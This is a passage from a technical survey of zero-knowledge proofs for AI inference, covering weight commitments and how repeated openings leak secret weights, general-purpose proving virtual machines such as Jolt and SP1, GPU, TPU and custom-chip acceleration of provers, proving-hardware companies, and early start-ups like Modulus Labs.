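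Some checks on the weights also need to be done only once. Sable's security analysis assumes that every committed weight is between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for open weights by recomputing the commitment, and the company could publish one range proof for each model if the weights are closed.

A reusable commitment protects customers only if every proof depends on it. Xia and colleagues found that proofs did not depend on the commitment in the version of zkLLM's code they optimized. Proofs still passed after the researchers changed the values of the weights.

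### How openings use up a commitment

Reusing a commitment is riskier when the weights are secret, because each opening can reveal something about them. In Sable, a column of 2^23 weights becomes a codeword of 2^24 numbers, and any half of those numbers is enough to recover the column. Each proof reveals 153 random groups of four numbers, out of 2^22 groups. After T proofs, someone who has kept them all holds, on average, a fraction

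1 − e^(−153T / 2^22)

of the codeword. This reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, and the weights then follow from linear algebra. One GPU making 4,096-token proofs without a break would produce that many in about 20 days.

The usual defence is to mix random numbers into the data before committing. To hide the weight 3, for example, a company could pick a random number a and commit to the line 3 + aX. Opening it at X = 5 reveals nothing about the weight, because any weight fits the answer for some value of a. A second opening at a different point determines the line and reveals the weight. In general, k random numbers protect the data for k openings.

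This is easy to manage for data that the prover uses only once. zkComposer knows from the model's architecture how many proofs will open each boundary commitment, usually two, and adds enough randomness for that number. But a commitment to the weights must last as long as the model is in service, and every proof uses up some of its randomness. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. After that, the company has to publish a new commitment and convince customers that it contains the same weights.

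Elliptic-curve schemes can avoid this limit. A Hyrax prover can keep the opened value inside another commitment and use new randomness each time.

In FlashProve-Next, Song removes the limit for a hash-based scheme by keeping the opened values secret. The codeword values and their Merkle paths become private inputs to an outer proof, whose circuit checks them against the published commitment. Each outer proof uses fresh masks, so the weight commitment can serve any number of requests. But the prover must prove all the hashing in those Merkle paths, whereas in Sable the verifier does that hashing directly.

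## General-purpose proving virtual machines

Committing to a witness, splitting a long proof and merging the parts all take specialist work. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) handles this work, so a developer can write an ordinary program and get a proof of its execution. In principle, a company could compile its existing inference code and prove it without designing any circuits. zkVMs can now prove an Ethereum block in seconds, but they are still far too slow for a language model because they prove matrix products one instruction at a time.

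### From program to proof

Most zkVMs prove the execution of programs compiled for RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors. zkSecurity, a firm that reviews proof systems, describes how this works in the zkVM Jolt. A compiler translates the source code into RISC-V instructions. An emulator runs them and records every step in an execution trace. The prover then proves that the trace is correct.

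Computing the neuron y = 3x + 2 for x = 7 takes six instructions. They move numbers between memory and registers (the processor's small storage slots), here called r1 to r5.

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the weight from memory into r1 | r1 = 3 |
| 2 | Load the input from memory into r2 | r2 = 7 |
| 3 | Multiply r1 by r2 and put the result in r3 | r3 = 21 |
| 4 | Load the constant from memory into r4 | r4 = 2 |
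| 5 | Add r3 and r4 and put the result in r5 | r5 = 23 |
| 6 | Store r5 in memory | memory holds 23 |

For each row, the prover has to show that the instruction matches the program's code at that point, which it can do by looking it up in a table of that code. It also has to show, using constraints or lookups, that the instruction's result is correct, such as 3 · 7 = 21 in step 3.

Finally, every read must return the value last written to that place. Otherwise a dishonest prover could claim in step 5 that r3 holds 20, and report 22 as the answer. In a common method, the prover lists every write as a place, a value and a time, such as (r3, 21, step 3). It lists every read in the same form, with the time of the write it refers to. Each read also writes the value back with a new time, and at the end the prover reads out everything that remains. The two lists must then contain exactly the same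 entries, which the prover can show with sums of fractions like LogUp's. The false read, (r3, 20, step 3), matches no write, so the sums differ.

A trace can have billions of rows. The zkVMs RISC Zero and SP1 therefore cut it into segments, prove each one with a STARK, and use recursion to compress the proofs into one. In tests published in Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* (2025), RISC Zero's final proof was 223 kB for both a program of 5,820 instructions and one of 65 million.

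Arun, Setty and Thaler designed Jolt around lookups. According to slides from a talk on Jolt, RISC-V has about 50 operations, and the XOR of two 32-bit numbers alone takes about 100 gates in an ordinary circuit. Jolt looks up each instruction's result using Lasso, so its circuit needs only about 60 gates per step.

### Speeds in 2026

Most of the recent speedup came from work on Ethereum, whose developers want computers on the network to check a short proof of each block instead of rerunning its transactions. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of proving at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, with proofs under 300 KiB. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that zkVMs had reached the 10-second target by December 2025 and that proving costs had fallen by a factor of 45.

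Proving also takes less hardware than it did. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that in November 2025, SP1 needed 16 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPUs to prove 95.4% of blocks in under 10 seconds. By July 2026, a preview version of another zkVM, OpenVM, did better with four GPUs, averaging 5.0 seconds over 7,200 blocks and finishing 99% of them within 9.7 seconds (Sun, 2026, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*). The preview isn't meant for production. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (October 2026) describes a trial of OpenVM on an Ethereum test network whose validators were still executing every block themselves.

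For programs other than Ethereum blocks, a more useful measure is processor cycles proved per second, where one cycle is roughly one instruction. In April 2023, RISC Zero reported about 91,000 cycles per second on a MacBook. In September 2026, a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* gave Jolt's speed on a MacBook as over 2 million cycles per second using only the CPU and over 10 million using the GPU. Part of the gain came from replacing elliptic-curve commitments with lattice-based ones, which let Jolt use 128-bit fields instead of 256-bit ones. In 2025, ZKsync reported that its zkVM Airbender proved 8.5 million cycles per second, from start to finish, on one Nvidia H100.

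a16z crypto, the investment firm that develops Jolt, estimates that proving a program now takes roughly 10,000 times as much work as running it. That figure is for programs that run on an ordinary processor. Neural networks usually run on GPUs, which do many multiplications in one instruction, so the overhead for a network is much higher.

### The cost of one token

GPT-2 has 12 layers with a width of 768. To process one token, each layer multiplies it by four 768 × 768 matrices in attention and two 768 × 3,072 matrices in the feed-forward part, which takes 7.1 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition to a running total). The 12 layers together take 85 million. Scoring the 50,257 possible next tokens takes another 39 million, for a total of about 124 million.

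In Starknet's tests, SP1 executed 65.3 million instructions to multiply two 128 × 128 matrices. That multiplication takes 2.1 million multiply-adds, so SP1 used about 31 instructions for each. Many of these presumably computed memory addresses, checked array bounds and controlled the loops. A tightly written program could do each multiply-add in about four instructions: two loads, a multiplication and an addition.

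| | 31 instructions per multiply-add | 4 instructions per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for one GPT-2 token | 3.8 billion | 494 million |
| Jolt on a MacBook's CPU | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Jolt on a MacBook's GPU | 6.4 minutes | 49 seconds |
| Airbender on one H100 | 7.5 minutes | 58 seconds |

Even in the best case, one token from a small 2019 model takes hundreds of millions of instructions, about as many as a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* reports for an Ethereum block. Jolt uses about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, so proving the token at 494 million cycles would take about 99 GB unless the prover split the trace.

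These estimates leave out softmax, normalization and the attention scores. They are also rough because some instructions take much longer to prove than others. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, a study of Ethereum's operations in SP1 and RISC Zero, found that cycle counts predict proving time only loosely. The estimates also apply only if the developer compiles the network directly to RISC-V. Running it through an interpreter inside the zkVM could require far more instructions. In tests reported in *vApps* (2025), code that ran on Ethereum's virtual machine inside SP1 took up to 832 times as many cycles as the same task written in Rust.

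For current models, the gap is too large for faster hardware to close soon. Qwen2.5-32B needs about 32 billion multiply-adds per token. If each takes four instructions, Airbender would need nearly two years to prove 4,096 tokens on one H100. Solberg's prover handled the same number of tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU.

A zkVM does extra work on a neural network mainly because it proves how the program computed each matrix product, instruction by instruction, so it cannot use Thaler's shortcut of proving only that the product is correct. Its generality also adds work that a network doesn't need. According to a16z crypto's *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown*, most zkVMs other than Jolt store each byte of a register as a separate field element. An 8-bit weight in a 64-bit register then takes up eight field elements, and the prover has to commit to all of them and check their ranges.

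### Tests with machine-learning programs

In Starknet's matrix test, run on a 24-core server without a GPU, SP1 took 881 seconds to prove the 128 × 128 product, OpenVM took 2,672 and RISC Zero took 3,810. The version of Jolt tested failed on anything larger than 32 × 32. Starknet's own prover, S-two, took 76 seconds. In 2013, Thaler's protocol took 0.13 seconds to prove a product with 4,096 times as many multiplications, although it used no commitments and was not zero-knowledge.

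EZKL's *Benchmarking ZKML Frameworks* compared proving tools on whole machine-learning models. EZKL's Halo2 circuits were on average 66 times as fast as RISC Zero and used 98% less memory. The company ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the four models that all the tested tools could run: a linear regression, a support vector machine and two kinds of decision-tree model. All four are simpler than neural networks.

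EZKL attributes its advantage partly to lookup tables and partly to avoiding a virtual machine. A zkVM typically handles 1,000 non-linear operations as 1,000 separate computations, while a compiler with access to the whole model can arrange them efficiently in one circuit.

### Precompiles for matrix products

Adding a precompile is one way to keep the zkVM but avoid most of the instructions. The program calls the precompile like a function, a dedicated circuit proves the operation, and a lookup or similar check ensures that the circuit's inputs and outputs match the trace.

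Blockchain developers use precompiles mainly for cryptography. In Starknet's tests, SP1 computed a chain of 32,768 Keccak hashes, the kind Ethereum uses. A precompile cut the instruction count from 559 million to 30 million and the proving time from 5,192 seconds to 657. But with only eight hashes, the precompile increased the proving time from 15 seconds to 59, presumably because the extra circuit adds a fixed amount of proving time.

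A precompile could prove matrix products with Thaler's protocol, which uses sumcheck. For two 128 × 128 matrices, the zkVM would then read 32,768 entries from memory and write 16,384, instead of executing 65 million instructions.

The saving depends on how many tokens the program processes together, because the zkVM reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With 1,000 tokens, each read is enough for 1,000 multiplications. A pass through GPT-2 with a single token would still involve about 124 million reads, each with its own memory check. Developers could avoid these reads by keeping the weights in a separate commitment that the precompile opens directly, but that would mean building most of a neural-network prover in addition to the zkVM.

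### Jolt without the processor

In Jolt Atlas, Benno and colleagues removed the processor altogether. The system reads models in ONNX, a standard file format that describes a network as a graph of operations on tensors (blocks of numbers). Each step in the trace is a tensor operation, because breaking the operations into processor steps for Jolt to prove would have lost the structure of the tensors. The prover checks whole tensors by comparing their multilinear extensions at random points.

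Jolt Atlas keeps Jolt's method of splitting large lookup tables. For example, a ReLU table for 8-bit numbers has 256 rows, but the prover can split the number into two 4-bit halves, each of which needs tables of only 16 rows. The number 37 is 0010 0101 in binary, so its halves are 2 and 5. The first bit gives the sign. For 37 it is 0, so the result is 2 · 16 + 5 = 37. If the first bit is 1, the number is negative and both parts of the result become 0.

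For functions such as erf, which is part of GELU, Jolt Atlas uses a cruder method to shrink the table. It divides every input by 4 before looking it up, so the table covers only a quarter of the range. Benno and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because most inputs are so far from zero that erf is close to 1 or −1 either way. But the change is large for inputs nearer zero, such as 1, where the result drops from 0.84 to 0.28. They report differences of up to 55 units on a scale where 128 represents 1, and call this acceptable for most tasks. Their benchmarks include proving times but no accuracy scores, so the effect on the models' answers is unclear.

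Jolt Atlas also replaces Dory, Jolt's commitment scheme at the time, with HyperKZG. Dory is worthwhile only for more than about 67 million values. HyperKZG is a variant of KZG, so Jolt Atlas needs a setup ceremony.

Jolt Atlas hides the weights with Jolt's BlindFold technique. The prover sends commitments to its sumcheck messages instead of the messages themselves, and writes the verifier's checks as a small circuit. The prover then merges the real values with a random set of values that also passes the checks, using a relaxed equation like the one in accumulation. The verifier sees only the merged values, which reveal nothing about the real ones.

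In their February 2026 paper, Benno and colleagues reported that Jolt Atlas took 14 seconds for nanoGPT, a model with about 250,000 parameters, and 38 seconds for GPT-2, on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory. By May, they listed 2.29 and 14.9 seconds on their code page. They compare the newer nanoGPT time with 237 seconds for EZKL, which makes Jolt Atlas 104 times as fast, but the EZKL figure comes from EZKL's own earlier benchmark, not from a run on the same laptop. Neither set of timings lists BlindFold as a separate stage, so they may not include the time needed to hide the weights.

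The GPT-2 example appears to process 16 tokens. By the estimates above, proving 16 tokens one instruction at a time would take Jolt between 13 minutes and 1.7 hours on a MacBook's GPU, about 50 to 400 times as long as Jolt Atlas. Jolt Atlas's speed per token is also close to that of zkGPT on a 16-core server. Much of Jolt therefore carries over to neural networks, but only once developers remove the part that makes it a virtual machine. DeepProve's proof system is also based on a zkVM, Ceno, according to Benno and colleagues.

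### Code around the model

Developers can use a zkVM without modifying it to prove the irregular code around a neural network. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, does many string comparisons and table lookups that depend on the text. Policy filters and the control code for AI agents also branch in ways that are awkward to write as a circuit. These programs run far fewer instructions than the model. Even if a tokenizer took 10,000 instructions per token, Jolt could prove the tokenization of a 1,000-token prompt in about a second on a MacBook's GPU.

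*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) divides the proving work for AI agents, which alternate between running a language model and calling external tools. It uses a specialized prover for the model. For the tools, it uses either a zkVM, which can prove that a tool's program ran correctly, or zkTLS, which can prove that data came from a particular web server. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

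If the surrounding code handles secrets, such as a company's private filtering rules, developers need to check that the zkVM can hide them. Catenaa's *A16z Crypto Updates Jolt zkVM, Questions ZK Label* (2026) reports a16z crypto's complaint that many zkVMs provide zero knowledge only if the developer wraps the proof in another proof system, which can take a lot of computation. The lattice version of Jolt, which set the 10-million-cycle record, also lacked zero knowledge when a16z crypto released it.

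A zkVM can also check other proofs by running their verifier as its program. This is practical if the verifier does little work, but verifying a hash-based proof requires a lot of hashing. In Starknet's tests, SP1 took about 2,900 instructions to process each 64-byte block with BLAKE2s, a close relative of the BLAKE3 hash in Solberg's prover. At that rate, the 4.2 million BLAKE3 runs needed to check a 4,096-token proof would take about 12 billion instructions, or 20 minutes at 10 million per second. Solberg's dedicated circuit would take about 12 seconds. A zkVM would need a BLAKE3 precompile to come close to that time, and when Starknet ran its tests in July 2025, neither SP1 nor RISC Zero had a precompile for any BLAKE hash.

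## GPUs and custom chips for proving

Better hardware can speed up a prover without changing the proof system. Blockchain companies and researchers have mostly worked on speeding up multi-scalar multiplications (MSMs) and number-theoretic transforms (NTTs). Provers for language models also spend much of their time on sumcheck, lookups and witness generation, so a chip that speeds up only MSMs and NTTs helps them less. Ordinary GPUs can run all of these operations, and they have carried over far better than custom chips.

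### The operations inside a prover

An MSM adds up curve points, each multiplied by a number, such as 5P + 3Q + 5R + 3S. Pippenger's algorithm, the standard method, first adds the points that share a multiplier, which leaves 5(P + R) + 3(Q + S). Real multipliers have about 256 bits and rarely match, so the algorithm cuts each one into short pieces and groups the points by piece. With 8-bit pieces, it repeats the grouping 32 times, once for each position in the multiplier.

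The amount of work therefore depends on the multipliers. Computer Architecture Today explains that many MSMs contain a large share of zeros, ones and other small numbers, which changes both the number of additions and how evenly a chip can spread them across its circuits. Commitments to a network's 8-bit weights also use small multipliers. Each weight fills only one of the 32 pieces of a 256-bit multiplier, so a chip's speed on random 256-bit multipliers is a poor guide to its speed on weights.

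An NTT evaluates a polynomial at many points. Modulo 17, for example, the powers of 4 are 1, 4, 16 and 13, and the single neuron's polynomial, 3 + 2X, takes the values 5, 11, 1 and 12 at those points. Evaluating a polynomial with 2^24 coefficients at 2^24 points directly would take about 2.8 × 10^14 multiplications. An NTT takes only about 2 × 10^8, because it repeatedly splits the polynomial in half and reuses the results. This requires combining numbers that are far apart in memory.

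Hash-based provers replace multi-scalar multiplications (MSMs) with encoding and hashing. Solberg's prover, Sable, still needs number-theoretic transforms (NTTs) because Reed–Solomon encoding is itself an NTT, but it runs them over a 31-bit field.

Lookups also require inversions modulo a prime, which are slow. In its original form, LogUp needs the inverse of X − f for every looked-up value f. Provers therefore invert in batches. To invert a and b, they compute t = 1/(ab) and then get 1/a = tb and 1/b = ta. The same method replaces millions of inversions with a single inversion, plus a few multiplications per number.

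### What limits each operation on a GPU

Xia and colleagues measured these operations on an Nvidia A100. The card could copy about 1.36 terabytes per second and, using one of its two integer pipelines, execute about 9.7 trillion integer instructions per second, or roughly 7 instructions per byte. Memory bandwidth should limit operations that do less arithmetic per byte than this, and the arithmetic units should limit those that do more.

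| Operation | Share of copying speed used | Main limit on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSM | 15–23% | Large-number steps that wait for earlier results |
| NTT | 26–39% | Scattered memory access and too few active threads |
| Reed–Solomon encoding | 74–76% | Memory bandwidth |
| Multiplying two lists of field elements | 88–100% | Memory bandwidth |
| Sumcheck with degree-2 polynomials | 31–59% | Rate of integer instructions |
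| Lookup | 0.8–5% | Threads that wait for each other during batched inversion, and instruction rate |
| BLAKE3 hashing | 12% | Rate of load instructions |

In the A100 tests, sumcheck was limited by how fast the GPU could execute integer instructions, and it used at most 59% of the copying speed. This contradicts an earlier proposal for doing the arithmetic inside memory chips, *SumcheckPIM*, which describes sumcheck as "fundamentally memory-bound". The difference matters for chip design because faster memory would have done little for sumcheck in those tests. The tests covered only low-degree sumcheck on one type of GPU, so the results could differ for higher degrees or other chips.

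The cause of slow NTTs is also in dispute. *ZKProphet* (2025) reports that NTTs take up to 90% of GPU proving time once developers have optimized the MSMs, and attributes their slowness to the GPU's integer pipeline. But Xia and colleagues found that NTTs used only 9% to 17% of the integer capacity. The NTT inside their Reed–Solomon encoder also used memory two to three times as efficiently as the standalone version on the same card. This suggests that the main problem is data layout, which better software could fix without a new chip.

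The lookup result may not apply to every prover. The GKR version of LogUp never divides, so its threads don't have to wait for a batched inversion.

### Accelerators for other provers

Nine of the twenty accelerators in the survey by Xia and colleagues mainly speed up MSMs or NTTs. None of the twenty focuses on lookups for non-linear layers, and only the GPU system ZKPoG speeds up witness generation. Yet lookups took 27% to 39% of the proving time in VeriLoRA, and witness generation took 44% in zkLLM with a 2,048-token prompt.

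MSM hardware would still have some use, since most language-model provers rely on elliptic-curve commitments, although Sable has no MSMs. The possible gain depends on the input length. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 tokens, VeriLoRA spends 46.7% of its proving time opening commitments, so even instantaneous openings would make proving at most 1.88 times faster. With 2,048 tokens, the share falls to 26.1% and the limit to 1.35 times.

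Several recent designs accelerate sumcheck, but their headline speedups can be misleading. For example, the chip design PipeSC is up to 2,756 times as fast as a CPU library at sumcheck, but only about 5 times as fast as existing GPU code.

That GPU code comes from *BatchZK*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, one of the three accelerators in the survey with results on neural networks. BatchZK is designed to produce many proofs per second rather than to shorten the wait for each one. In both sumcheck and Merkle trees, the work halves at every step, so a GPU that handles one proof at a time soon has idle threads. BatchZK assigns a fixed group of threads to each step and streams proofs through them like an assembly line. While one group builds the bottom layer of one tree, the next group builds the second layer of the previous tree. The GPU needs to hold only about two trees' worth of input data, however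 many trees are in the batch.

On an Nvidia GH200, BatchZK produced 9.52 proofs per second for VGG-16, an image classifier, on 32 × 32 pixel images. An earlier prover, ZENO, took more than 40 seconds for one such proof. BatchZK's throughput was more than 259 times that of earlier GPU systems, probably partly because its proof system doesn't use multi-scalar multiplications (MSMs) or number-theoretic transforms (NTTs). But each of these classifications takes only about 313 million multiplications, while a pass through a 7-billion-parameter language model with 2,048 tokens takes on the order of 10^13.

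The evidence from the other two, ZK-Flex and LegoZK, is weaker. ZK-Flex reports results for neural-network circuits. LegoZK reports results for three small image classifiers, but they come from simulations of a chip that had not been built.

### Why fast parts give modest speedups

*Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) uses a GPU to speed up sumcheck in Spartan, a general-purpose prover. Each round's challenge depends on the previous message, so the GPU and CPU must exchange data in every round. Chimera keeps the large tables on the GPU, returns only a few numbers per round, and leaves the last rounds, whose tables are small, to the CPU. The time for sumcheck and the work directly around it fell from 673 to 84 milliseconds, a speedup of 7.99 times. The full proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast.

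These figures show roughly how much of the original time sumcheck took. If it took a fraction f and became 7.99 times as fast, the new proving time is

1 − f + f/7.99

of the old one. A speedup of 1.27 means that this equals 1/1.27, or 0.787, which gives f = 24%. A speedup of 1.64 gives f = 45%. Even with an infinitely fast sumcheck, the proof would be only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The estimate is approximate because Farheen and Tsoutsos measured the 7.99-fold speedup on much smaller inputs than the full proofs. According to Xia and colleagues, the polynomial commitment becomes the next bottleneck.

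Custom hardware shows the same pattern. The survey includes PipeZK, a chip design for elliptic-curve provers. It also includes a design by Hirner and others for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

| Design | Hardware | Accelerated part | Speedup of the part | Speedup of the full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipeZK | Custom chip | NTT | Up to 197.5× | 5× for Zcash, 10× on standard benchmarks |
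| PipeZK | Custom chip | MSM | Up to 77.7× | Same proofs |
| Hirner and others | FPGA | Hash-based commitment | Up to 264× | 3.85× |
| Chimera | GPU and CPU | Sumcheck | 7.99× | 1.27–1.64× |

Software changes can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM and timed its proof for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 tokens:

1. Keeping the prover running between stages, instead of restarting it, saved 2.3 seconds.
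2. Using Pippenger's algorithm to open commitments added 1.3 seconds.
3. Keeping the witness in integer form while generating it added 2.2 seconds.
4. Keeping intermediate results on the GPU, instead of swapping them to disk, saved 1.3 seconds.

Together, the changes reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Pippenger's algorithm is normally faster, but it has a fixed overhead. The three large openings took about as long as before, and the three small ones became 33% slower. The integer witness had saved 4.8 seconds on a different server, possibly because that server's disks were busier. Some of the final timings mix runs from both servers, so the totals are not exact. The test doesn't rule out a faster zkLLM, but it shows that developers have to measure the complete proof on the machine they plan to use.

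### Using AI chips for proof arithmetic

AI companies already own many chips that multiply matrices of 8- and 16-bit numbers. To use these chips for proofs, programmers have to express arithmetic on large field elements as products of small numbers.

Ordinary long multiplication can take this form. To multiply 47 by 36, put the digits of 47 into a matrix and multiply it by the digits of 36:

[[7, 0], [4, 7], [0, 4]] × (6, 3) = (42, 45, 12).

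The result stands for 42 ones, 45 tens and 12 hundreds, and carrying turns it into 1,692. A chip can do the same with bytes instead of decimal digits. It handles the matrix product well but the carrying poorly, because each digit depends on the carry from the one before.

*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs proofs on a GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices for neural networks. It rewrites both sumcheck and the encoding step of a hash-based commitment as matrix products. While the tensor cores multiply, the GPU's ordinary cores reduce the results modulo the prime and other threads fetch the next data. TensorZKP proved a circuit with 2^25 (about 34 million) multiplication gates in 215 milliseconds, 36.2 times as fast as earlier GPU provers. The speedup applies to the whole proof because TensorZKP accelerates most of the main steps. The circuit was a generic benchmark,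 so the speedup for a language-model prover could differ.

*Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH, which runs MSMs and NTTs on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A TPU processes data in blocks of 1,024 numbers, and rearranging individual numbers can take one cycle per number. The best algorithms for other hardware need many rearrangements to carry digits in arithmetic and to handle the scattered memory access in NTTs. These algorithms ran about 30 times slower when Tong and colleagues moved them to TPUs without redesigning them.

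MORPH avoids carrying by storing each number as its remainders modulo several smaller numbers. With 7 and 11, for example, 5 becomes (5, 5) and 9 becomes (2, 9). Multiplying each position separately and taking remainders again gives (3, 1), the remainders of 45.

The chip still has to reduce the product modulo the proof system's prime, such as 17. It can do this without first reconstructing 45:

1. The number 22 has the remainders (1, 0), and 56 has the remainders (0, 1). Both equal 5 modulo 17.
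2. Combining these constants with the remainders 3 and 1 gives 3 · 5 + 1 · 5 = 20.
3. The sum 3 · 22 + 1 · 56 is 122, which is too large by 7 · 11 = 77. Since 77 equals 9 modulo 17, the chip subtracts 9 from 20 and gets 11, which is 45 modulo 17.

The constants never change, so step 2 is a matrix product when applied to a long list of numbers. The TPU's matrix unit computes this product on 8-bit pieces.

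MORPH does more arithmetic than the usual NTT algorithm so that it can rearrange data less often. On eight TPU v6e chips, it reached up to 10 times the NTT throughput of GZKP, a GPU prover running on an Nvidia V100, and up to 1.2 times its MSM throughput. The V100 dates from 2017, so the comparison doesn't show that TPUs beat current GPUs.

MORPH also targets fields of 256 bits or more and doesn't cover sumcheck or lookups, so it would help a prover like Sable very little. But Tong and colleagues mention earlier work in which TPUs broke the GPU record for NTTs of up to 2^17 values with primes below 32 bits, the size that small-field provers use.

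AI chips could help even more with the witness. An integer model's matrix products fit a chip's 8-bit matrix units, as long as no sum exceeds the field's prime. Xia and colleagues suggest that the prover could then get much of the witness as a by-product of running the model, instead of recomputing it in field arithmetic.

### What became of the proving-chip companies

Ingonyama, Supranational, Cysic, Fabric Cryptography and Irreducible all set out to sell specialized proving hardware or software for such hardware. By late 2026, none of them appeared to sell a chip suited to sumcheck over small fields.

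According to Blockworks' *ZK tech startup Ingonyama secures $21M in seed funding*, Ingonyama raised $21 million with a longer-term goal of making proving chips, but started with software. In 2026, its GitHub page listed a GPU library, ICICLE, and a prover for phones, but no chip. The company has worked on sumcheck as provers have moved toward it. Ingonyama's *SUMCHECK ENGINEERING* (2026), a job advertisement from August, asks applicants to explain why a simple sumcheck algorithm might beat a newer one on an Nvidia L4 GPU. ICICLE already includes sumcheck, but its version took 84.2 milliseconds on a table of 2^22 entries, compared with 28.7 milliseconds for Chimera's.

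Supranational's contribution is also GPU software. Xia and colleagues used its library, sppark, to check their MSM measurements.

Cysic has designed a chip called the C1 and two products that use it, a portable device about the size of an iPad charger and a larger one for data centres. Cysic's *Generate Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Real Time* gave 2025 as the expected release year, but Cysic's later documentation gives 2026. That documentation lists AI verification among the larger product's uses. The C1 supports common prime fields and hash functions, which a small-field prover would need.

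Cysic's published results for its chip concern hashing. *Cysic研报*, 0xjacobzhao's report on the company, gives the chip's speed as 1.31 million proofs of the Keccak hash per second. It also says that Cysic analyzed hardware for HyperPlonk, a sumcheck-based prover, and found that sumcheck was still the bottleneck. In April 2026, Cysic released Venus, proving software for GPUs and FPGAs. The press release, published in Digital Journal as *ZK Prover Code "Venus" Released to Dramatically Reduce L2 Fees* (2026), says only that support for custom chips will come "eventually".

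Fabric Cryptography chose a programmable processor over a chip that runs one fixed algorithm. Its partner Polygon Labs argued that proof systems change too fast for fixed-function chips. The recent shift from elliptic curves and 256-bit fields to hashes and small fields supports this argument, since a chip built for the older provers would not suit the newer ones.

Fabric Cryptography's chip has taken longer than planned. In 2023, the company's chief executive expected production to start the next year (Fierce Electronics, *Fabric’s VPU for crypto acceleration to be produced next year, CEO says*). SiliconANGLE (2024) described a product range that went up to a server with 21 processors. In 2025, Fabric was still producing its first generation, according to the invitation to its demonstration event, *Custom Hardware for Cryptography*. The invitation also listed a session on the company's emulation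 system. Fabric does not appear to have announced since then that the chip is shipping.

Irreducible built a proving service on FPGAs and raised $24 million in January 2025, according to The Block's *Paradigm co-leads $24 million Series A for ZKP infrastructure startup Irreducible*. Its proof system, Binius, uses binary fields, which need little circuitry and suit hashing. They suit neural networks less well. In a binary field, 1 + 1 equals 0, so the integer sums in a matrix product need extra circuits. Later in 2025, co-founder Jim Posen spoke at a bitcoin++ conference about simpler proofs that people could make on consumer hardware instead of servers.

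Academic researchers are also trying to make chips more general. Mingyu Gao and co-authors note that earlier accelerators each served a single protocol and a narrow set of operations. Their design, GenZA, runs three proof systems, including HyperPlonk and the hash-based Plonky2, on one array of identical units.

### The clusters that prove Ethereum blocks

Ethereum was a large potential market for companies making proving chips, but the clusters that prove its blocks within seconds use GPUs. Many of these GPUs are RTX 5090s, a consumer model that Mopro's *Client-Side GPU Acceleration for ZK* cites as an example of the hardware such projects use.

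The clusters have also become much smaller. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reported that when Succinct first showed real-time proving in May 2025, its prover handled over 600 million processor cycles per block. The company estimated that a suitable cluster could eventually cost as little as $100,000. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) reports that real-time proving then required about 200 high-end GPUs, and that Venus proved a block in 7.4 seconds on 24 GPUs in April 2026. By July, OpenVM's preview version needed only four. Better software accounts for much of this reduction, and each improvement raises the speed that a custom chip would have to beat.

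Some of the low-level code is becoming standard too. Succinct used to tune its code by hand for particular GPUs, which made it harder for people with other cards to compete on its proving network. *SP1 Integrates NVIDIA cuPQC to Optimize Proving with NVIDIA Accelerated Computing* describes replacing that code with a library that Nvidia maintains. The library's functions can run inside a larger GPU program, so the prover doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory between steps. Developers of neural-network provers could use the same library for any operations their provers share with SP1.

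GPU clusters built for blockchain proving are harder to reuse. A neural-network prover could use many GPUs at once only if it split its proofs into parts, as zkComposer does, and each part would have to fit in an RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory.

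## What start-ups proved on small and mid-sized models

Several start-ups have built products that prove AI models' computations. The early ones used blockchain proof systems such as Halo2 with few changes and could handle only very small networks. Those that moved on to language models mostly used sumcheck and GKR. Lagrange Labs has published the most detailed results, for models of up to 270 million parameters, and outside researchers have rerun its prover. There is much less evidence that anyone pays for these proofs.

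### Modulus Labs

Modulus Labs began by measuring existing tools. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) tested six proof systems on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple stacks of neuron layers, and recorded how proving time and memory grew with the networks' size and depth. Five of the systems (Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2 and Plonky2) were general-purpose, and only zkCNN was written for neural networks.

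According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, one small network took 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN's method. Cao and colleagues describe the overhead as about 1,000-fold, but noze points out that these figures give only 75-fold. The benchmark led noze to plan its own prover.

CoinDesk (2023) reported that Modulus Labs had raised $6 million. Two crypto venture funds, Variant and 1kx, led the round, and the company listed the Ethereum Foundation, Polygon and Solana among its angel investors.

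Modulus Labs's prover, Remainder, combines GKR with the hash-based commitment Ligero. In *Scaling Intelligence*, Arsenis, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested it not on a neural network but on a decision forest, which sends each input through many trees of yes-or-no questions and combines the results. Remainder proved 128 trees on 128 inputs in under 54 seconds, about 180 times as long as a CPU needed to run the forest. All 16,384 tree evaluations have the same structure, which suits GKR because the prover can treat them as copies of one small circuit.

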